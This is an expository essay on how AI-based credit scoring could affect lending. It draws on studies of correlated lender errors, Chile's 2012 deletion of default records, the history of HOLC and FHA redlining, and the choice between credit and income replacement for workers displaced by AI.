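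American lenders already share some tools, including Desktop Underwriter and Upstart's models. Lenders can add their own rules, so an applicant who gets a poor score from a shared model will not necessarily be refused everywhere. Nordqvist points out that using different suppliers may not help much, because two brands of software can rely on similar information and make similar errors. Researchers would need to follow the same applicants across several lenders to find out how serious the problem is.

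Unrelated mistakes also let more bad applicants borrow. Suppose each of the five lenders wrongly accepts 10% of bad applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 41% of bad applicants who apply to all five will get a loan from at least one, compared with 10% if all five use the same model. Lenders that expect this will charge everyone more.

The 2025 draft includes a version of the model in which lenders' mistakes are unrelated. This version has no single low rate and no indiscriminate lenders at the top of the market. Rates rise steadily, and the most precise lenders charge the most. Nordqvist reports that in the 2026 paper, shared mistakes can lower the rate at a given level of precision but still make the average borrower pay more, because more of the lending happens at high rates.

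The average interest rate can rise even when the rates lenders charge fall. In an invented example with 100 borrowers, when lenders' mistakes are unrelated, 60 borrowers pay 10% and 40 pay 20%, an average of 14%. When lenders share the same mistakes, the two rates fall to 9% and 19%, but only 40 borrowers get the lower one, so the average rises to 15%.

### Applying again after a refusal

A good borrower can recover from one lender's mistake only by applying to another. In *Searching for Approval*, Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) studied this process in the American mortgage market. They matched mortgages from a government-sponsored company with the borrowers' credit reports, which record an inquiry each time a lender checks them, and used the number of inquiries to measure how many lenders each borrower had tried.

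Borrowers who searched a lot for a loan paid higher rates than those who searched little, even though shopping around should lead to a cheaper loan. They were also less likely to be approved and more likely to fall behind on their payments, even when compared with borrowers who looked similar on paper. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of them were searching because lenders kept refusing them. As a check, they looked at borrowers whose chance of refusal was below 1.25% and found that those who searched more paid lower rates.

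The risk of refusal makes people accept worse offers. Another application helps only if the lender approves it, so someone with a 50% chance of approval behaves as if searching took twice the effort. The researchers estimated that borrowers dislike one more search about as much as paying an extra 0.3 percentage points in interest, or $30 a month on an average loan. Lenders can charge more when they know applicants are reluctant to keep looking.

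Mistakes at some lenders can therefore raise prices at others. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if half the lenders in an area refused a particular group at twice the normal rate, the group's average mortgage rate would rise by 0.29 percentage points, partly because lenders that treated it fairly would also charge it more. Their estimate was about deliberate discrimination, but a faulty model shared by half the lenders might have a similar effect.

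Repeated applications also create adverse selection. Credit bureaus hide a borrower's most recent applications from lenders so that people can compare offers without penalty. A lender therefore cannot tell a first-time applicant from someone four other lenders have just refused, and it has to set rates that account for both. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2020) warned that better screening with AI and big data could make this adverse selection worse. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) describes a similar effect over time. When one bank screens more strictly, it worsens the future pool of applicants for every bank, which gives them all a reason to screen more strictly too.

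In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, by contrast, a precise lender does better when it chooses borrowers after less precise lenders have chosen theirs. The less precise lenders have already accepted many of the bad borrowers who would have fooled it, and have left behind good borrowers whom only it can recognise. Shared mistakes therefore have one benefit for people whom ordinary lenders refuse, because a specialist can make money by finding them, but only if it has something better than the model everyone else is using.

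### Competition and the price of car loans

The optimistic view also assumes that competing lenders will pass their savings on to borrowers. Evidence from American car loans suggests that this depends on the borrower. In *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, Yannelis and Zhang (2021) compared interest rates in counties where a few lenders dominated with rates in counties where many competed. Rates were lower in the more competitive counties for borrowers with credit scores above 600, but higher for those with scores below 600. In both groups, rates differed by about one percentage point between counties with very different levels of competition.

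They attribute this to the cost of building a good screening model, which is mostly the same however many loans the lender makes. If a model costs $1 million, a lender with 50,000 loans pays $20 per loan, while one with 2,000 loans pays $500. In a crowded market each lender has fewer customers, so it spends less on screening and approves more borrowers who default. Lenders then charge higher rates to cover the defaults. This has little effect on safe borrowers, because few of them are bad risks. For risky borrowers, it can raise rates by more than competition lowers them by reducing lenders' profit margins.

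Other patterns in the data support this explanation. Default rates were lower where a few lenders dominated, and lenders there were more likely to buy an extra data product from the credit bureau TransUnion. These are correlations, and counties with many lenders may differ in other ways. But Yannelis and Zhang found the same pattern when they followed counties over time and when they looked only at specialist car lenders.

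Risky borrowers in competitive counties also took out more loans. Competition was therefore associated with wider access to credit at a higher price, which supports part of the optimistic view.

AI could change this pattern by making good models much cheaper to build. In its summary of the study, the Becker Friedman Institute suggests that firms could also get better screening for less money by pooling their efforts. But pooled screening would make lenders more likely to refuse the same people. Borrowers might do best if lenders shared the cost of collecting data but built their own models, though errors in the data would still affect every lender's model.

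### When Chile deleted its records

The best test of whether information widens access to credit comes from Chile, which in February 2012 ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in unpaid debts. This cleared the records of 2.8 million people, around a fifth of all adults. The aim was mostly to help poorer people with small defaults, especially those affected by the 2010 earthquake, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*.

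Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2021), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used bank records for the whole country to work out who gained and who lost. After the deletion, banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but not those on shop cards, utility bills and other debts. The researchers trained one set of models to predict default with the deleted records and another without them. They then compared people whose predicted risk fell after the deletion with those whose predicted risk rose and those whose predicted risk barely changed.

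| | Looked safer after the deletion | Looked riskier after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | about 608,000 | about 2.1 million |
| Change in predicted default | down 29% | up 22% |
| Change in new borrowing | up 11.8% | down 6.4% |
| Average change per person over six months | up 17,000 pesos (about $34) | down 14,000 pesos (about $28) |

Total borrowing in the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to almost 35% within a year, while rates on large loans did not change.

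Most of the people who lost out had paid their bills, but lenders could no longer tell them from similar people who had not. Borrowing fell by the largest percentage among poorer people, whom the law was supposed to help. Deleting the records usually made little difference to richer borrowers, because lenders had enough other information about them.

The main uncertainty is whether the comparison group was unaffected. Liberman and colleagues tested this with people whose unpaid debts were just above or just below the limit of 2.5 million pesos. Among those whose predicted risk had barely changed, clearing the record did not change borrowing.

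The study did not count benefits outside the credit market. A clean record may help someone find a job, and knowing that a default will eventually be erased gives borrowers some insurance against bad luck. The deletion was also a single event in one country, and lenders soon began collecting data on new defaults. Still, the study is good evidence that hiding information from lenders can reduce lending overall and hurt careful borrowers who have little money.

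The Chilean results suggest that giving lenders more information would increase total lending. They also suggest that some people would borrow less, like the roughly 608,000 people who borrowed more when lenders knew less about them.

### A real fall in income

Better prediction helps people who are safer borrowers than their records suggest, but it could hurt the claims handler. If she is going to lose her job to AI, she is a worse risk than her record suggests, and a lender that foresaw this would no longer overestimate her ability to repay. Large losses of income would put many people in the same position.

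Better prediction could still help some of her colleagues. Suppose half of all claims handlers will keep their jobs and have a 5% probability of default, while the other half will lose them and have a 45% probability. A lender that knew only their occupation would estimate an average of 25%. If it recovered nothing after a default, it would need to charge 40% interest, so a lender with a 36% rate ceiling would refuse them all. With better data, it might learn that some of them handle disputed injury claims, which still need a person, and could lend to the half who will keep their jobs at about 10.5%.

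The same data would identify the people who will lose their jobs. Lenders would have to charge them about 91% interest to break even, and a more accurate model would only make lenders more certain of that rate. To borrow at a rate they could afford, these people would need another way to repay, such as a house they could sell or a partner's wages.

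## The view that automated lenders would repeat redlining

People whose wages are at risk can still borrow if they have a house or savings to borrow against. In the United States, who has these assets depends partly on who could get a mortgage several decades ago. Many fair-lending advocates and researchers therefore expect automated lenders to turn away the same kinds of people that earlier lenders did, even if nobody intends it.

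Families whom lenders refused in the past could not buy homes, so they had less wealth to pass on and shorter records of repaying debt. Their children and grandchildren now apply for loans with smaller deposits and less credit history. Software trained on past loans links these traits to default and refuses many of these applicants, so they build up less wealth too. *Historic Redlining's Effects on Home Mortgages Today*, published by the American fair-lending advocacy group NCRC, argues that the lines on housing maps from the 1930s "remain etched into the landscape of many American cities". The group was answering sceptics, including some academics and banks, who consider redlining no longer relevant.

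Even an accurate model can pass on the effects of past refusals to lend. Suppose two claims handlers earn the same salary and each pay $1,500 a month on a mortgage. One has $36,000 in savings, inherited from parents who owned their home. The other has $3,000, because her parents rented. If both lost their jobs and had no other income, the first could keep paying for two years and the second for two months. A lender would be right to consider the second a greater risk, although neither has ever missed a payment. If her parents rented because lenders had refused them, that refusal would now be making it harder for her to borrow.

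### How a neutral model can single out a group

Software that learns to imitate loan officers' decisions will copy their prejudices. Models that predict default, like those Nair and colleagues described, avoid this problem, but they can still treat groups differently through proxies, which are facts correlated with group membership. Many American neighbourhoods are so segregated that an address can be a proxy for race.

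Leaving out the obvious proxies may not help much, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a minority, and three characteristics, one each from shopping, phone use and past jobs, are each three times as common in that minority as among everyone else. An applicant with one of these characteristics has a 43% chance of belonging to the minority. If the three are unrelated within each group, an applicant with all of them has an 87% chance.

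Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) call this triangulation in *Fair Models in Credit*. They studied more than 100,000 small Spanish loans, using data that included applicants' web browsers and screen resolutions. They found that apparent fairness between broad groups could hide larger gaps between groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as age, sex and number of children.

Bank records could help a careful saver whom a lender would otherwise judge by her address. But if past loan refusals left one group with lower savings on average, a lender using those records could still approve that group less often.

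### What a lender never finds out

A lender learns whether someone will repay only by lending to them. If it refuses 1,000 applicants, it cannot tell which refusals were mistakes. Its repayment records cover only the people it accepted, so if a model is trained on those records, its predictions about everyone else are guesses.

A model trained on accepted applicants can overestimate or underestimate the risk of lending to others. Suppose loan officers used to hold Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, for reasons they did not write down. The few Black applicants they accepted would have been unusually safe, and a model trained on those cases might underestimate the risk of lending to other Black applicants. But mistakes in a group's favour are easier to correct, because the lender makes the loans and sees the defaults. A lender that is too harsh doesn't find out whether the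 applicants it rejected would have repaid.

A lender could learn how often the people it normally refuses would default by lending to some of them. Suppose it lent $1,000 for a year to each of 200 such people. If 30% defaulted and repaid nothing, the others paid 20% interest, and the lender's funds cost 5%, it would lose about $42,000. It would then know the group's default rate to within about six percentage points. But rivals could see the new credit records of those who repaid and offer them cheaper loans, so the first lender might not recover its loss.

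### The subprime trap

Bouyamourn and Tolbert's *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a lender whose ignorance lasts indefinitely. In the model, a majority group and a minority group are equally profitable to lend to on average. A mainstream bank charges a low rate and a subprime lender charges a high one. Both must keep the probability of a large loss below a fixed limit, a common banking rule known as value at risk.

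For a single group of borrowers, the rule comes down to this condition:

σ ≤ (μ + L)/z

Here μ is the lender's average profit and L is the largest loss it will tolerate. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the lender expects its profit to vary. The number z depends on how often the lender will accept a loss greater than L, and is about 1.645 if the limit is 5% of the time.

Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn $5 on every $100 it lends and will tolerate a loss of $20. It can lend if it believes σ is no more than about $15. The minority group's true σ is $12, but the bank believes it is $20, so it refuses to lend to the group. The subprime lender charges more and expects to earn $15, so it can accept a σ of up to about $21 and lends to the group. The mainstream bank sees none of the repayments, so the following year it still believes σ is $20 and refuses again.

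A temporary subsidy can end this. In the example, a promise to cover $7.90 of losses per $100 lent would bring the bank within its limit. The bank would then lend, observe the repayments and lower its estimate towards $12. Once the estimate fell below about $15, it would no longer need the subsidy, and the subprime lender would have to match the bank's rate to keep any customers.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert built the model to explain a finding by Bayer, Ferreira and Ross that Black and Hispanic borrowers, including those with good credit records, were more likely than others to use high-risk lenders. They did not test the model on data. The trap is one possible reason for the pattern, but lenders' marketing could also produce it.

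The model probably makes the trap look stronger than it is by assuming that only the lender that made a loan sees whether the borrower repaid it. American lenders can usually look at credit reports. A bank would learn something from those reports, though not everything, because a borrower who struggles with a subprime loan might have managed a cheaper one. On the other hand, the model's bank probably learns too quickly. It gives its initial belief no more weight than one new observation, so a few loans would be enough to correct it. A real bank might want hundreds, and borrowers may default only years into a mortgage.

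The model also treats all lending to a group as a single gamble. This makes most sense when borrowers are likely to default together, which is more true of people whose occupation AI might replace than of members of a racial group.

### Who drew the maps, and who used them

The best-known example of lasting exclusion from credit is American redlining, which people often trace to maps drawn by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). Congress created the HOLC in 1933 to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages during the Depression. It bought about a million troubled loans from lenders and gave the borrowers easier terms.

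HOLC began its mapping programme in September 1935, after it had made about 90% of these loans. With help from local estate agents and appraisers, its staff graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A (safest) to D (riskiest) and coloured the D areas red. Race was an explicit factor in the grades. According to the form for one area of Tacoma, Washington, the area might have earned a low C if Black and "low class Foreign families" had not lived there. The agency used the maps to judge the risk of loans it already held and to manage the resale of homes it had repossessed.

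The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured new mortgages made by private lenders, which let borrowers get lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller deposits. By 1949 it was insuring the mortgages on about a third of newly built homes. Its underwriting manual treated the arrival of "undesirable racial or nationality groups" as a risk to a property's value.

The FHA also had its own maps. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) explain in *The HOLC Maps* that the FHA used surveys of individual city blocks, and that its July 1935 instructions called for a map marking every block where at least 10% of households were not white. HOLC gave the FHA copies of its own maps sometime between 1937 and 1940, and the FHA probably used them to check its own research.

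Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, compared what the two agencies did. The FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans, so the researchers used land records in three cities to find more than 16,000 HOLC and FHA loans, then matched the borrowers to census records.

| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans to Black borrowers |
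|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 25 of 3,540 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0 of 556 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 1 of 238 |

The researchers could match only about two thirds to four fifths of FHA borrowers, so they may have missed a few loans. But the FHA was already avoiding the areas that HOLC would later colour red, and its lending pattern barely changed after HOLC finished the maps of these cities in 1937 and 1938.

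Eleven of the 25 Baltimore loans went to Morgan Park, a prosperous neighbourhood beside a Black college. The neighbourhood had been built for Black residents, and its deeds barred white people from living there. Borrowers there could meet the FHA's standards because the area was suburban and fully segregated, which suggests that the agency was especially averse to racially mixed neighbourhoods.

Private lenders differed in how closely they followed the FHA. One in Baltimore wrote in January 1937 that FHA approval of a nearby property gave it "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". Savings and loan associations, which took local deposits and made mortgages, continued to lend in areas the FHA avoided, though they might ask for a larger down payment or faster repayment. Some families who could not get a mortgage bought their homes on contract, which meant they did not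 own the home until they had made the last payment and could lose everything they had paid if they missed one.

There is much less evidence that private lenders used HOLC's maps, which the agency tried to keep confidential. Historians still disagree about how well it succeeded. One argues that HOLC's parent agency taught lenders to draw their own four-colour maps, so HOLC's methods could have spread without its maps.

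Newer evidence confirms that the FHA's exclusion of Black borrowers was nationwide. Hamm (2026), in *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US*, reports that researchers digitised more than 100,000 federal mortgage records from 38 states. Between 1935 and 1947, Black Americans received 2% of FHA loans, although they made up 10% of the population. They made up 10% of veterans but received 5% of the loans backed by the Veterans Administration. Immigrants received about 10% of FHA loans and were just over 9% of the population, so the agencies' written hostility to some nationalities did not shut out immigrants as a whole.

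Share of population is a demanding benchmark, because fewer Black families could afford to buy a home. But Black families were about 4.5% of homeowners outside farming areas, more than twice their share of FHA loans. Less is known about later decades, when the two programmes were much larger. Equitable Growth's *The Distribution of Federally-Insured Mortgages* (2025), which describes a project to collect records up to 1975, calls systematic data scarce.

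### What happened on either side of the lines

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, followed neighbourhoods in 149 cities from 1910 to 2010. They compared strips a quarter of a mile wide on either side of HOLC's boundaries, where residents had access to much the same jobs and transport.

The two sides of a boundary often differed before the maps existed. In 1930, Black people made up 8.6% of residents on the D side of an average C–D boundary and 2.4% on the C side. To allow for this, the researchers laid a grid over each city and looked for lines that HOLC could have drawn but did not. They gave the most weight to lines where the gap between the two sides had widened before 1930 in the same way as across the real boundaries. If the maps had no effect, the gaps across real and imaginary boundaries should have changed similarly afterwards.

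The gap in the Black share of residents widened until 1970 across the real C–D boundaries but disappeared by about 1960 across the imaginary ones. The next table compares the lower-graded side of real boundaries with the higher-graded side.

| | D side compared with C side | C side compared with B side |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of residents | 11 points higher in 1970, 3 points higher in 2010 | more than 8 points higher in 1970, about 2 points higher in 2010 |
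| Home ownership | 3 to 4 points lower until 1980, 1 to 2 points lower from 1990 | 5.5 points lower in 1950, 7 to 8 points lower from 1990 |
| House values | about a quarter lower in 1980, less than 3% lower in 2010 | about 7% lower in 2010 |

HOLC coloured the C areas yellow, and almost no Black people lived in them or in the B areas before the maps. The lasting gaps between B and C areas therefore suggest that a middling grade could do harm too. The size of these gaps is less certain, because when the researchers looked only at boundaries that seemed to have been drawn arbitrarily, such as to complete a shape on the map, the gap in home ownership between B and C areas in 2010 was 3.5 points, half as large.

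Aaronson and colleagues estimate that from 1950 to 1980 the redlining maps explain 15% to 30% of the gap between C and D areas in home ownership and in the Black share of residents, and 40% of the gap in house values. Most of the gaps shrank after the 1970s. New laws against lending discrimination may have helped, but the researchers could not show that they did.

Growing up in a low-graded area may have had lifelong effects. In *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues linked children in the 1940 census to tax records from the 1970s and to the 2000 census. A 2019 conference abstract on the same question, *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Holc “Redlining” Maps on Children*, reported that the maps reduced children's schooling, and that children from the lowest-graded areas later had lower incomes and more poverty.

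### Did the maps cause the damage?

Fishback and colleagues doubt that HOLC's maps had such a large effect. They studied nine of the ten largest American cities and found that the boundaries followed differences that already existed. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were 9% lower just across the boundary in what would become D areas than in what would become C areas. Over the following decade, prices and occupations on the D side got worse relative to the C side.

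The researchers also built a statistical index that used facts such as rents, house prices and occupations, but not race, to predict which districts would receive a D. Black districts looked worse on this index than white districts with the same grade, whereas they should have looked better if the map-makers had marked them down for race alone. The researchers conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains between 4% and 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. The 20% figure comes from a hypothetical case in which every boundary moves 100 metres into the D area, which would put about a fifth of those households in a C area.

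Discrimination still mattered, because employers, landlords, estate agents and city governments had already left most Black families with few places to live except poor, crowded districts. According to Fishback and colleagues, those districts would almost certainly have received a D even if the map-makers had not known who lived there. A present-day lender that removed race from its model could get much the same result, for the same reason.

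The disagreement about cause depends partly on how much local experts knew. If estate agents could see signs of decline that do not appear in the census, they would have drawn the real boundaries where neighbourhoods were about to diverge. The imaginary boundaries would then be a poor comparison, even if they looked similar in 1930.

Aaronson and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem. HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so they compared 27 mapped cities just above that limit with 26 unmapped ones just below it. In 1930, 48% of households in the mapped cities owned their homes, compared with 46% in the others. By 1980, the rates were 55% in the mapped cities and 58% in the others. House values and rents also grew more slowly in the mapped cities.

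That is the best evidence that the maps themselves did harm, but it comes from 53 small cities and doesn't explain how confidential maps could have changed so much lending. The evidence that the FHA excluded most Black borrowers is stronger, because it comes from loan records and the pattern began before the maps. The maps may have added to the damage, but they mostly recorded a segregated housing market that many institutions had helped to create.

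### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Redlining shut out many people who could have repaid. A Black teacher with a steady salary could fail to get an FHA-insured mortgage because of her neighbours' race. Savings and loan associations made loans that the FHA would not insure. By contrast, a lender that refused claims handlers because AI was about to take over their work might be right that most of them would be unable to repay.

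A temporary subsidy works in the subprime trap because the bank's belief is wrong and lending corrects it. If profits on loans to claims handlers did vary as much as the bank feared, it would keep needing $7.90 per $100. If those borrowers lost most of their income, average profit would fall too and the subsidy would have to grow. Lending to them would then be a form of public support, with no prospect that the bank would eventually lend without a subsidy.

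A mistaken forecast about an occupation would also be easier to discover than one about a neighbourhood. Lenders already have many customers who are claims handlers and can see whether they keep paying. Employment figures would show whether insurers were still hiring claims handlers. The FHA had few customers in the neighbourhoods it avoided, so it could learn little about those neighbourhoods from its own records.

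But redlining was sometimes right about risk. The FHA feared that house prices would fall when Black families moved into white areas, and in the racial climate of the time they often did. The FHA probably made the falls worse by refusing to insure mortgages there. Automated lenders could do something similar in a town that depended on one insurance company, if they refused mortgages to its staff because they expected AI to replace them. The refusals would not cause the company to replace its staff, but they would leave fewer people able to buy houses. Prices would then fall and lenders would recover less after each default, which would make their caution look justified.

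Ordering companies to ignore a real risk can also cause harm. *The Bronx Is Burning* (2025) studies plans that 26 states developed in the 1960s to stop insurers from avoiding poor urban neighbourhoods. The plans prohibited insurers from considering hazards in the surrounding area, and in declining districts a payout could exceed the building's value. The study finds that the plans reduced investment in housing. Mortgages do not reward borrowers for losing their homes, but a lender required to ignore a likely loss of income could leave people with debts they cannot pay.

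### What would carry over

Even brief exclusion could do lasting harm. Suppose lenders refused the claims handler a $250,000 mortgage because they expected her to lose her job, and ten years later she still had it. Had she received a thirty-year loan at 7.2%, she would have paid off about $34,500 of the debt by then and gained from any rise in the value of her home. Instead, she would be starting a mortgage ten years closer to retirement, and would have less to fall back on if AI did eventually replace her.

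Lenders might also judge people by a group label instead of their own prospects. HOLC's D grade covered far more people than the Black families it is now associated with. In the nine cities that Fishback and colleagues studied, 92% of homeowners in D areas were white. "Claims handler" could be an equally crude label, because it would also cover handlers whose jobs were safe.

The savings and loan associations are a better precedent because they changed the terms of a loan when they recognised that the property might lose value. A lender worried about the claims handler's job could likewise ask for a larger deposit or offer a fifteen-year mortgage, though either would still exclude people with little money.

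Workers in moderately exposed occupations could be affected along with the most exposed. If the history of HOLC's C areas is a guide, they could lose a good deal, because lenders would otherwise have treated them as ordinary borrowers.

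## The view that lost income is the problem, not lost credit

Unlike many victims of redlining, a claims handler who lost her job to AI and never found another at similar pay might be unable to repay a loan. The loan would help her for a few months and then leave her in debt. People who take this view see a lender's refusal as a symptom of her lost income, and would rather replace that income through public payments, insurance or a share in the ownership of capital.

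A loan moves income from one time to another. Over two periods, what a person spends and earns has to satisfy this condition:

c₁ + c₂/(1 + r) = y₁ + y₂/(1 + r)

Here c is spending, y is income and r is the interest rate. Borrowing L dollars raises spending now by L and lowers it later by L(1 + r), which is worth L today, so the right side does not change. A transfer of T dollars adds T to the right side.

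Suppose the claims handler is out of work for six months. Her living costs are $3,400 a month and her unemployment benefit is $1,900, so she borrows $1,500 a month, or $9,000 in total. At 20% interest over three years, she has to repay about $334 a month. She can easily afford this if she returns to her old salary of $6,000. If her next job pays $3,500, she has only $100 a month to spare, which is less than the first month's interest of $150. Some economic theories imply that lenders make such loans too readily.

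The condition fails if she defaults, because part of the loan then becomes a transfer from the lender. It also fails if the loan raises her later income, y₂, by giving her time to train or find a better job. This second possibility is the main reason to doubt that lost credit is only a symptom of lost income.

### What economists propose

The economists who have recently argued for replacing lost wages write mainly about taxes and ownership, so the implications for lending have to be inferred. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) start from governments' reliance on wage taxes. If AI displaced workers, revenue from those taxes would shrink just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood favor relying more on consumption taxes, and in their model the revenue pays for an equal lump sum to everyone.

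They also want the public to own part of the AI economy before wages disappear. A government could hold shares through a sovereign wealth fund, or individuals could hold shares in AI companies directly, which is called universal basic capital. Either would act as insurance. In the earlier example, output rises from 100 to 120 but wages fall from 60 to 48. Revenue from a 30% tax on wages would fall from 18 to 14.4, while revenue from a public stake that received a tenth of all capital income would rise from 4 to 7.2.

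In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) similarly expect that if AI could do every essential task, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Only policies that spread that income would then reduce inequality for long, whether through basic capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Korinek and Lockwood are warier of taxing the ordinary return on capital while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because such a tax discourages investment.

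Automation could make the economy richer and still leave some households worse off. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models one case in which total consumption is 18% higher with automation than without it. But low-skilled households with little wealth consume less, because their wages fall and they own too little to gain much from higher profits.

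Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that supporting displaced workers should be a priority but doubts that a large basic income would do it well. He suggests subsidising work, including tasks people find meaningful but nobody pays for today. Lenders might be more willing to lend against a subsidised wage than a benefit, since creditors in most American states can take part of a defaulting borrower's wages.

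None of this would necessarily slow the loss of jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that a proportional tax on profits leaves a firm's best choice unchanged. If a firm earned $100 by automating a task and $80 by keeping a worker on it, a 30% tax would leave $70 from automating and $56 from keeping the worker, so the firm would still automate. A basic income would not change that comparison either. In the paper's model, however, insurance that replaces more of displaced workers' income reduces the harm layoffs do to the wider economy.

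### Credit as a bridge to another job

The best reply to this view is that credit helps people through a change of work. Someone with no savings and no credit may have to take the first job she is offered. If she can borrow, she can wait for one that pays better or makes more use of her skills.

Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2024), in *How Credit Constraints Impact Job Finding Rates, Sorting, and Aggregate Output*, measured this effect by linking American credit reports to employment records. They studied 217,000 people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2002 and 2006. On average, these people had enough unused credit, mostly on cards and home equity lines, to replace 29% of a year's earnings.

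People with high credit limits may also be people employers prefer, so a simple comparison could mislead. Because credit limits tend to rise as an account gets older, Herkenhoff and colleagues compared workers of the same age, with similar earnings and jobs, whose oldest card accounts had been open for different lengths of time. The table shows the estimated effect of a credit limit that is higher by 10% of the worker's earlier annual earnings. The pay figures cover the 98,000 people who worked throughout the year after the layoff.

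| Group | Extra time to find a job | Extra pay, as a share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.33 weeks | 1.85% |
| Aged 40 or under | 0.38 weeks | 3.29% |
| Over 40 | 0.31 weeks | 0.99% |
| Had used an above-average share of their credit | 0.71 weeks | 5.27% |
| Had used a below-average share | 0.24 weeks | 1.11% |

The overall result means that $4,520 more credit led to about $840 more pay a year for someone who had earned $45,200, the average among those who found work. The extra credit also raised the chance of working for a firm in the top quarter by average pay by 1.5 percentage points. The gains were largest for people who had already used much of their credit, probably because they were least able to wait for a better job.

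The result for pay looks more reliable than the one for search time. Controlling for past defaults barely changed either result. But when the researchers used differences in local housing supply instead of the age of accounts, they estimated a similar effect on pay, 1.67%, and a much larger but less precisely estimated effect on search time, 2.22 weeks.

A worker can benefit from credit without borrowing, because knowing that she could borrow if her savings ran out lets her spend them more freely while she looks for work. A lender that cut her credit limit when a layoff looked likely would therefore harm her even if she owed nothing. In *What new administrative data reveals about access to consumer credit*, Herkenhoff and Phillips describe credit cards as a form of unemployment insurance. They also found that people whose credit improved when an old bankruptcy disappeared from their records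 became more likely to work for themselves. Those who went on to hire a first employee borrowed $40,000 more than similar people whose bankruptcies were still on their records.

Losing credit could therefore worsen the damage from lost jobs. In a 2016 draft of the job-search study, Herkenhoff and colleagues simulated the 2007–2009 recession with permanently tighter credit limits. Employment recovered faster, because people who could not borrow took whatever work was easiest to find. But the jobs were worse, and output per worker was 0.28 percentage points lower.

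Even so, a dollar of credit had only about half the effect of a dollar of unemployment insurance on job search time and pay. A borrower has to repay the dollar or default on it, which makes her more cautious about using it to wait for a better job.

### When the old pay does not come back

Many of the workers in the study lost income only temporarily. Those who had work throughout the following year earned 20% more, on average, than before the layoff. The workers had lost their jobs at particular firms while other firms were still hiring for similar work. If AI took over claims handling everywhere, a laid-off claims handler could not find another such job by searching longer.

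Credit might still help the claims handler find another kind of work. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI can do some essential tasks alone but others still need people. Workers move into those other tasks and are well paid because the economy cannot do without them. The claims handler could borrow $9,000 to live on while she learned to handle disputed injury claims, then repay it once she was earning $6,000 a month again. In a future where AI can do every essential task, she would have nothing to train for, and the same loan would only leave her in debt.

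When she is laid off, she and her lender may not know whether her pay will recover. A public payment would help her either way, but a loan would help only if her pay recovered. A cautious lender would refuse the loan or charge for the risk.

Earlier borrowing can also remove the benefit. The study measured unused credit, and Herkenhoff and colleagues warn that people who borrow heavily while employed may have to take a worse job if they are laid off. In CitriniResearch's scenario, households run up credit card debt to keep paying their mortgages, so they would have little credit left to change careers.

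### Borrowing against a public income

If public payments replaced wages, lenders could in principle lend against the payments instead. Suppose the claims handler received $2,000 a month for life and had no other income. Her living costs are $1,800 a month, including $700 in rent. She wants to borrow $6,000 for a used car at 12% interest over three years. The repayments would be $199 a month, which she could just cover with the $200 she has left after living costs.

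She would have trouble repaying the loan if prices rose by 3% a year and her basic income did not. Her costs would be $1,854 a month in the second year and $1,910 in the third, leaving $146 and then $90 for the car. Growiec and colleagues discuss tying a basic income to total output or to the stock of capital, because a fixed sum would soon become trivial in a growing economy. A lender would care how the basic income was set for the same reason.

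She could also apply for a mortgage. Since she would no longer pay rent, she would have $900 a month for payments, which at 7.2% over thirty years would support a loan of about $133,000, little more than half of the $250,000 she could have borrowed on her old salary. Property tax, insurance and repairs would reduce the loan further. The lender would also have to believe that the payments would continue for thirty years.

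A public income has a clear advantage over a wage because no employer can end it. But the legislature could cut it for every recipient at once. A lender with 1,000 borrowers who relied on it would face the same kind of concentrated risk as one that had lent only to claims handlers.

### What lenders must count and cannot seize

Two American rules have opposite effects here, and the first protects applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from discounting or excluding income just because it comes from public assistance. Lenders must look at the applicant's own circumstances, not at statistics about a group. Some poorer households receive vouchers that help them pay for a home, and in *Section 8 Housing Choice Voucher Homeownership Program* (2015) the bureau warned lenders that refusing to count these vouchers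 as income could be illegal.

The rules seem to protect benefits better than salaries from judgments based on group statistics. The ban on using such statistics covers public assistance, pensions and part-time pay, but does not mention an ordinary full-time wage. A lender could therefore treat a forecast about claims handlers as a reason to doubt that one claims handler's salary would last, but could not use statistics about benefit recipients in the same way.

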